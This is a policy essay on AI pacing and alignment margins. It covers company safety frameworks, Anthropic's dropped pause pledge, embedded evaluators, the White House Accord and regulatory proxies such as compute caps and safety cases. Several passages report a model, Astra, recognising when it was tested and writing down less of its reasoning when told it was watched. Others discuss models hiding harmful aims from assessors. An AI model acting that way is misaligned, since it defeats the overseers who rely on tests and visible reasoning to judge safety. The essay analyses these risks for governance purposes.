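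Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will take more than $7 trillion over five years, and argues that frontier companies must outpace their competitors to earn a return on it. Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some protection from this pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its seven founders also control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders who disliked a delay could sell their shares but would find the delay hard to overrule.

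The founders' intentions therefore count for more than they would at most listed companies. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with AI improving its own successors, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If he is right, the company's commercial hopes depend on the activity that most needs an alignment margin. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain. Wang and Soni report that the company had said earlier that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July.

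### The share price and the missing witness

On the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI. There are several reasons not to take this as proof that investors reward restraint, though a supporter of the race to the top might see it that way.

Anyone who bought shares in November could already have read about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus five weeks earlier. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy. Tech Trenches puts the morning's rise at about 7%, so more than half of the day's gain came later, closer to the funds' deadline for buying. The essay also called for a law that would make rivals wait too, and investors may have liked that proposal more than the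 delay.

The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and was already moving sharply. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher on 19 November, at about $111. By the last close before the essay they had fallen to about $92, and the jump on 30 November still left them slightly below their first-day opening price. At most, the price is evidence that investors did not regard six weeks as a serious threat to the company.

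Tech Trenches complains of a more basic problem, which is that outsiders cannot verify the dates Anthropic gives. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed, and nobody else can tell what its staff did with the time.

That makes the delay a weaker example to others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down for one another only if each can see what the other is doing, and players in the laboratory race copied choices they could see. A rival that doubts Anthropic's announced schedule has no more reason to wait than if Anthropic had announced nothing. Embedded evaluators could help, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. They would need permission to publish the run's planned and actual start dates, and which jobs used the company's newest models between those dates.

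## Whether voluntary commitments to wider margins have held

Since 2023, frontier developers have promised restraint in safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can rewrite whenever they like. The promise closest to keeping an alignment margin is to stop training or releasing models until the company's precautions are good enough. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their frameworks so that their promises depend partly on how careful their rivals are.

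### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level in any of them, OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. But if a rival builds or releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", though only if it meets four conditions.

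1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless release raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will choose the least guarded model that is good enough, so safeguards on a second model add little. The argument doesn't apply to misalignment, because each misaligned system adds its own danger. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI adds another with an independent 10% chance, the total rises to 19%. The condition about overall risk should therefore stop OpenAI from relaxing its alignment work,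 but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. 80,000 Hours (2026) paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." That captures the pressure on OpenAI but leaves out the conditions. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents the two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it guarantees little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards.

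A less noticed weakness matters more for alignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model at the High level of self-improvement, the capability to help build its successors, triggers only security controls. OpenAI's main protection against such a model comes at the Critical level, where the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

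OpenAI faced the halt rule in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its Astra model. It paused some training for a few weeks and held a significant number of research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also began rewriting the framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes. Astra was on sale by early September. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe. OpenAI held back only in part and for a short time. A company that wanted a large alignment margin would have treated the testers' answer as a reason to wait.

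### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in its original 2023 policy, writing that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with its scaling (quoted in PC Gamer). It kept the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not adopt similar commitments, but many readers took the pledge to be unconditional.

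Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic in effect describes two alignment margins, one that it considers right and a smaller one that it can promise on its own. The distinction matters most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself plans to record and analyse all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish reports that outsiders review, but it says it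 "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change.

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action by everyone.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might find the strictest precautions impossible. As an example, Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

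Anthropic also worried about how a pause would affect the rest of the industry. If it stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument about careless winners, used here as a reason to withdraw a promise. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, but it may have been getting closer. Two weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from misalignment for a model that crossed the threshold and explain how it had dealt with them.

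In place of the old pledge, an appendix to the new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it promises to delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
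| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the situation most like the present race, in which several competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. Even if all its competitors were careful, it might not have strong evidence of this. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of finding strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead can require it to keep a margin only while that lead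 lasts.

Critics objected mainly to the change's effect on trust. Mowshowitz's thezvi post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. The post also raises an awkward question for the race to the top: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes its first reaction as "rather negative" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing precautions.

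Semafor reports that an executive defended the decision to TIME by asking what sense it made to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a reasonable argument against an unlimited pause but a weaker one against a short pause, since the delays of 2026 suggest that a frontier company can survive a few weeks or months behind schedule. Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended pledge with a fixed one, such as a promise to wait up to three months whatever its rivals did, but it made every promised delay depend on them.

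Google DeepMind had already taken a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Why "I will slow if you do" can leave everyone racing

A promise that depends on what rivals do can be a good one. The payoffs below are invented, and each is what a company gets from one period of competition with a single rival.

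| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Without promises, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both developers race and get 1. Suppose each makes a binding promise to slow if the other slows. Then neither can get 0 while the other gets 4, so either both slow and get 3, or both race and get 1.

Both outcomes are consistent with the promise. If both companies are already racing, neither has met the other's condition, so both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. One solution is to make the condition depend on the rival's promise instead of its conduct, so that neither company has to slow down first. For example, each could agree to slow down on 1 March if the other has signed the same agreement by then.

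Alternatively, one company can slow for a short trial and continue only if its rival follows. Suppose the competition lasts ten periods and the company loses 1 point in a one-period trial. If the rival then matches it for the other nine periods, the company gains 2 points in each, or 18 in total. The trial is worth making if the chance that the rival will follow is above about 6%. A company that slows alone may find it hard to catch up, though. If it also lost half a point in every period after an unmatched trial, the chance would have to be above about 24%.

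On these numbers, a developer gives up fairly little by delaying for a limited time to find out whether rivals are willing to follow. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run in November could show whether they are, although the company has not said what it will do if nobody follows.

Companies also need to check whether a rival has met the condition. If they demand strong evidence and cannot get it, they will keep racing even when their rivals have slowed, but a rival can pretend to slow if they accept weak evidence. Anthropic admits in its appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It hopes developers will invest in demonstrating their safety in ways others can understand.

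### Endorsements of a slower pace

In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier companies called for work on the tools that pacing would need. The letter is good evidence of opinion inside the companies, but it did not commit any of them to slow down, because employees can't bind their employers.

Chief executives went further in September, at least in words. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the day Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". At least one major developer, Meta, did not join them.

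None of the three replies named a speed, a date or a condition for slowing. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, noticed this weakness at once and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the public would know that the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. His test is a little unfair, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone. But it is useful for identifying endorsements that require a company to give something up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later delays partly meet this test, though neither company committed itself to a slower pace from then on.

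### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has made the most progress on its promise to admit embedded evaluators, a promise that did not depend on its rivals. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, about a month after Amodei made the promise, that Anthropic had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of that access.

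- Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.
- Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what Anthropic removed.
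- Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control in the negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. OpenAI promised a similar scheme within hours of Anthropic's commitment but was much slower to put it into practice. In mid-October, METR's arrangement with Anthropic was the one in operation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

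Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, since banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. They would receive as much material as employees do and would leave some of it unread, since they would also be designing their own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same announcement "the best news I've seen all week". Both can be right, because six people can find serious problems without being able to show that there are no others. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator with power over the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can publish its worries but can't stop a training run.

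Companies guard the facts that rivals most need when deciding whether to slow down. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, yet this information would show whether it had slowed. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with the stated aim of protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

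Publishing the evidence could speed up the race, which is a good reason to keep it private. METR could still share its main findings freely and tell readers when they relied on evidence it couldn't publish. Confirming the dates of a delay would give rivals most of the information they need while revealing few secrets. Anthropic has the people to do this but has not promised that they will.

### The White House Accord

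On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page document commits each signatory to four "layers of controls and audits".

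1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board, which oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

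Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Trump called them "morally binding". The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, but they will meet regularly to develop standards. In the accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

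None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so Gan expects no slowdown from them. They also don't set a level of alignment. A developer that aimed exactly at its best estimate of the threshold and one with a large margin could both sign the accord and fully honour it, if their controls worked as intended. The text also makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves out the danger that one company's speed creates for the others.

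Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did bring in Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step". He may have found audits easier to accept because they don't limit how fast each company moves. In October, Reuters similarly described evaluators as a safeguard that AI companies promote because it would not slow development.

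### Which promises lasted

Companies have kept the commitments that caused little delay, and have dropped or qualified those that could have made them fall behind the leading AI developers.

| Commitment | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic will keep a sixfold buffer in scale between its models and dangerous capabilities | Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 |
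| OpenAI will halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI paused some work for weeks in August 2026 and began rewriting the rules |
| Anthropic will add stronger protections once models might help with chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic activated them in May 2025 and has kept them |
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | METR began work in October 2026, subject to redactions |

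The sixfold buffer is the closest any of these documents comes to a numerical margin, although it concerned capability and not alignment. Anthropic's tests had to show that a substantial further increase in scale would not give a model a dangerous capability. In 2024, the company found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict capabilities well enough to set one precisely. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate the effects of further scaling. It did not give competition as the reason. A company can abandon a margin simply because it doesn't know how to measure it, and alignment is harder to measure than capability.

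Anthropic's protections against weapons are the best evidence in favour of voluntary commitments. The company promised them before it knew how to build them, and it says the promise led its staff to develop better filters for dangerous content. It also applied them without being certain that its models were dangerous enough to need them, as a developer with a margin should. But it says the burden was reasonable, and it doubts that this will be true of later precautions.

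Procedural commitments have not fully held either. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible, and it disclosed the lapse itself. Publishing such failures somewhat embarrasses a company but doesn't slow it in the race, and it lets outsiders see when a commitment has changed.

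Companies also copy one another's procedures. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its 2025 framework that two of its report types parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. This race to the top has produced more testing and disclosure, but no shared promise to wait.

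A company can still take a larger margin than it has promised. Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and the delay in November was voluntary. But a rival deciding how fast to go needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, when its lead may be shorter and the model more dangerous, and the policy gives no assurance about that.

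## Whether law can set a margin when the threshold is unknown

A law could give rivals the assurance that a company's own policy cannot, because every developer would face the same rule and a penalty for breaking it. It could also remove a legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its guide for companies, *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), that competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may violate US antitrust law by restricting output, and may need an exemption from Congress.

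Congress can't usefully order developers to aim well above the alignment threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is or how far any system is from it, so inspectors and courts couldn't tell who had obeyed. The law has to regulate a proxy instead, something officials can observe that usually goes with a larger margin. Whatever the proxy is, a developer may be able to satisfy it without making its system any better aligned.

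### What existing laws require

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find, but none sets a margin or a speed.

| Law | What it asks of developers | Who decides how much safety is enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Mostly the developer, under the European Commission's supervision |
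| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Disclose safety procedures and tests, report critical incidents | The developer |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. The EU's law is the strictest of the four because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them, but it gives no figure for how low the risks must be.

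New York came close to setting a standard for release. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and made the act similar to California's.

SB 53 gives a voluntary margin some legal force. If a company promised in its framework to wait three months before using a new model for research, California could fine it for breaking the promise. But the company could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

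California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. Those bodies would choose the standard, and they might compete for customers by being lenient.

### Four proxies for a margin

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people propose to pace AI, "no one knows what that means". Most of the proposals regulate one of four things.

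| Proxy | What it measures | How officials could check it | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Days between finishing a model and using it for capability research | Records of which model each research job used | Make many small upgrades that don't count as new models |
| Cap on compute for AI research | How much compute goes to capability research | Audited accounts of all the company's compute | Label capability research as safety work or customer service |
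| Safety case with a risk ceiling | The estimated chance of a catastrophe | Independent assessors judge the developer's evidence | Find lenient assessors, or train models to do well on the tests |
| Licence before training or release | Whether a model meets the regulator's conditions | Officials review the plans or test the model | Stay just below the size that needs a licence |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It is the only one of the four proxies that has to address alignment directly. A waiting period or a compute cap gives a developer time, which it may use to work on alignment or to prepare its next training run. How well a licence works depends on its conditions, which could include any of the other three proxies.

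If developers need a licence only to release a model, they can still use an unlicensed model internally to build its successor. If they need one before training, officials have to judge the model before it exists, using its planned size and the behaviour of earlier models.

To enforce a waiting period, officials need to know where all of a company's compute is going, just as they do for a cap. Counting days isn't enough because, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could break the rule on computers that nobody monitors. He wants companies to regularly report where their compute is going and outside auditors to verify the reports.

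Auditors would still have to decide what counts as capability research, and some research is hard to classify. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, improves both its safety and its usefulness. A cap can also weaken as methods improve. If researchers learned to get twice as much from each chip, 15% of a company's compute would achieve what 30% did before.

Safety cases depend on evidence that is getting harder to obtain. If an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding harmful aims, and the law allows only 1%, the developer needs evidence about 25 times as likely to come from an aligned model as from one hiding its aims. A test that an aligned model always passes and a deceptive model passes 10% of the time would lower the assessor's estimate only to 2.4%, still above the limit. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down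 AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. Tests that a model can recognise provide much weaker evidence than the test in this example.

### The proposals of 30 November

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei outlines five principles for federal legislation.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
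2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private organisations test the models, and the government can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make later models more capable. An agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
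5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law restricts the development of the most powerful models themselves.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei describes two ways to apply the fifth principle. The law could limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless they take corresponding safety measures. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the levels.

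Amodei's outline gives a number only for the waiting period, which it sets in days. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would help officials see how dangerous a model is, while the capability levels would require safety to keep up with capability. The outline leaves it to an agency to decide whether to build a margin into those levels by requiring stronger safeguards than it thinks a model needs.

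Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their statement a few hours later. They proposed limiting how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed people's, and raising that limit in steps as safety methods improve. Before moving up a step, a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the risks of the next one. The first test would be whether people could monitor the model and understand what it was doing.

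OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A bigger problem for an alignment margin is that perplexity measures capability, so a regulator could use it to tell when a company had reached the next step, but not whether the company's safeguards were good enough for that step.

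As UA.News describes OpenAI's plan, a company's safeguards need only match the step it is about to take. A rule with a margin would require safeguards good enough for the step after that. OpenAI also doesn't specify the government's role or the consequences for a company that breaks the rules, so Amodei's plan is easier to turn into law. But both agree that a more capable model should need stronger proof of safety.

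Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would spare regulators from deciding how large a margin superintelligence needs, but they would still have to decide how capable a system could be before it counted as superintelligent, and how aligned the systems just below that level had to be.

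### Arbitrary regulators and rules that protect incumbents

The power to block a model invites arbitrary decisions. In his earlier essay, Amodei proposes limiting this power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse) and adding safeguards against political favouritism. Lifland doubts that any procedure can prevent disputes over these decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather give the power to the government than trust companies to judge their own work. A fixed waiting period gives officials less room for favouritism because they can apply the same wait to everyone. Amodei's version would let an agency extend the wait, which again leaves some room for favouritism.

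Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, as David Sacks did in 2025. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised revisions addressing whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

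The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the charge misunderstands how capture works. According to UA.News, he argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and most of them distrust the companies. That makes capture less likely at the start, but an agency with the power to license models would still exist after public attention faded, and could be captured then.

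Whether a rule protects incumbents depends largely on the proxy it uses. Audits, evaluators and safety cases cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they burden the small one more unless the law exempts it. Amodei's earlier proposal would exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of compute. A waiting period most hurts whichever company has the best new model, so it would be a poor way for a leader to keep others out.

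A cap on compute for capability research can preserve a company's lead or remove it, depending on how the cap is set. Suppose one company has twice as much compute as another. If each may use up to 10% of its compute on capability research, the larger company keeps its two-to-one advantage. If both are limited to the same fixed amount, the smaller company can catch up. A fixed cap would be fairer to newcomers, but it would take away the lead that lets a careful developer keep a larger margin than the law requires.

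### Compute caps or safety cases

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how to pace frontier AI development. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) sets out the project's objections to a system in which a company must persuade auditors that a model is safe and stop development if it can't.

- Auditors would have to judge cases that nobody knows how to make. There is no convincing way yet to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, even in theory. With so much pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies could then claim official approval.
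- The system might slow development too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may turn out to be weaker than expected.
- Some dangers don't depend on how a company uses its own model. A thief who stole its research methods could build something worse.
- Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now gives something up, which makes its intentions more credible.
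- A company that feared a halt might avoid tests likely to reveal bad behaviour, or stop releasing models, and the public would then know less about what AI can do.

As a stopgap, Westover suggests making companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or barring them from using any model made after January 2026. Another option is to cut the compute they use for AI research to 10% of their total at the end of 2026, or to nothing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that, under a cap, cuts the share of compute it devotes to capability research from 64% to about 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to about 51%, and the share for non-capability research rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year, which they think is probably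 not enough.

The best reply is that a cap slows a developer down but doesn't stop it from building a misaligned system. A company could obey a 15% cap for years and still use a model that had failed every alignment test to help build its successor. A cap also slows careful and careless developers equally, so it gives neither a reason to improve alignment. If developers had to prove that a model was safe before going further, those that solved alignment problems sooner could move sooner. The 15% figure is also a judgement, even if auditors can measure compliance with it precisely.

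This reply depends on assessors who can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. They often can't now, so Westover has the stronger case about what to do first. But somebody eventually has to decide when to relax a cap, and measuring compute won't help with that decision. The two sides also disagree less than the title of Westover's post suggests. Westover wants governments to assess risks when they decide how fast AI should develop, and Lifland supports the power to block dangerous models. A law could impose a cap or a waiting period now, with the power to block as a backup, and rely more on that power as the tests improved.

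### What a risk ceiling can promise

Even with better assessors, a risk ceiling would still have problems. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines a regulator that must make two promises without knowing how productive safety research will be. One is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and the other is a deadline for each capability, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead.

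Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He sets a ceiling on the hazard of about 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay. A short calculation shows when the promise to stay under the ceiling conflicts with the promise to meet the deadline.

1. Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
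2. At the productivity Gan assumes, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short, and no rule can keep both promises.

With a shorter deadline, safety research has to be more productive. By the same calculation, a country that could accept only three months of delay would need at least 82% of Gan's assumed productivity, while one that could accept two years would need 41%. Cutting the ceiling to a tenth of its value would also raise the requirement, from 57% to about 90% with a one-year deadline.

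A fixed delay makes the arrival dates certain but not the risk, while a ceiling fixes the monthly risk and lets the delay vary. The next table compares the two using Gan's equations. The fixed delay is a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual pace and compute does not grow. Every row uses the same value for how dangerous the model would be without any safety research.

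| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Delay under the risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what Gan assumes | about 81% | more than 16 months |
| As Gan assumes | 40% | 12 months |
| Twice what Gan assumes | about 6% | less than 12 months |

A waiting period or compute cap has the same weakness as the pause. Lawmakers can choose how much time developers get, but they can't know how much alignment that time will produce. With a ceiling, they can't tell industry or the public how long the delay will last. If safety research goes badly, the pressure to abandon the ceiling will grow.

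Even a monthly ceiling that everyone obeys can allow a lot of risk, because the risk accumulates. An industry that spent a year at Gan's ceiling would have about a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. At the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month for each company, three companies would have about a 30% chance over a year. A law that used a monthly ceiling to secure a large margin would also need to limit total risk over the whole period.

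Gan finds a policy that can keep both promises when safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. For the first year, the developer stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can do the same capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

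The obstacle is that customers get no compute for the whole 30 months. A company that sold nothing for that long could hardly quadruple its compute every year, so the policy probably needs a government willing to pay for the chips. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had, which may seem a small loss compared with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, a milder version with 7.5 months of learning reduces that loss to 4.1%.

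Gan's results also support Westover's case for starting early. At full speed, the industry would reach the ceiling just after month 13 of takeoff, so a regulator that waited until then would have little room left to slow it down safely. In the main example, a year-long pause helps most at the start, because its safety lessons then apply to every later model. A pause of any length that begins after about month 16 makes things worse if safety research continues at its usual pace, because the models already in use are so dangerous.

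A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier lessons become outdated. In Gan's example, safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of its early results lose their value. The best time to begin the pause is then a little after month nine, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. A regulator unsure which case it faced would therefore lose little by starting early.

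### Changing the price of compute

Governments could also slow developers by making compute more expensive, for example with a tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, but it may also make the system harder to keep safe.

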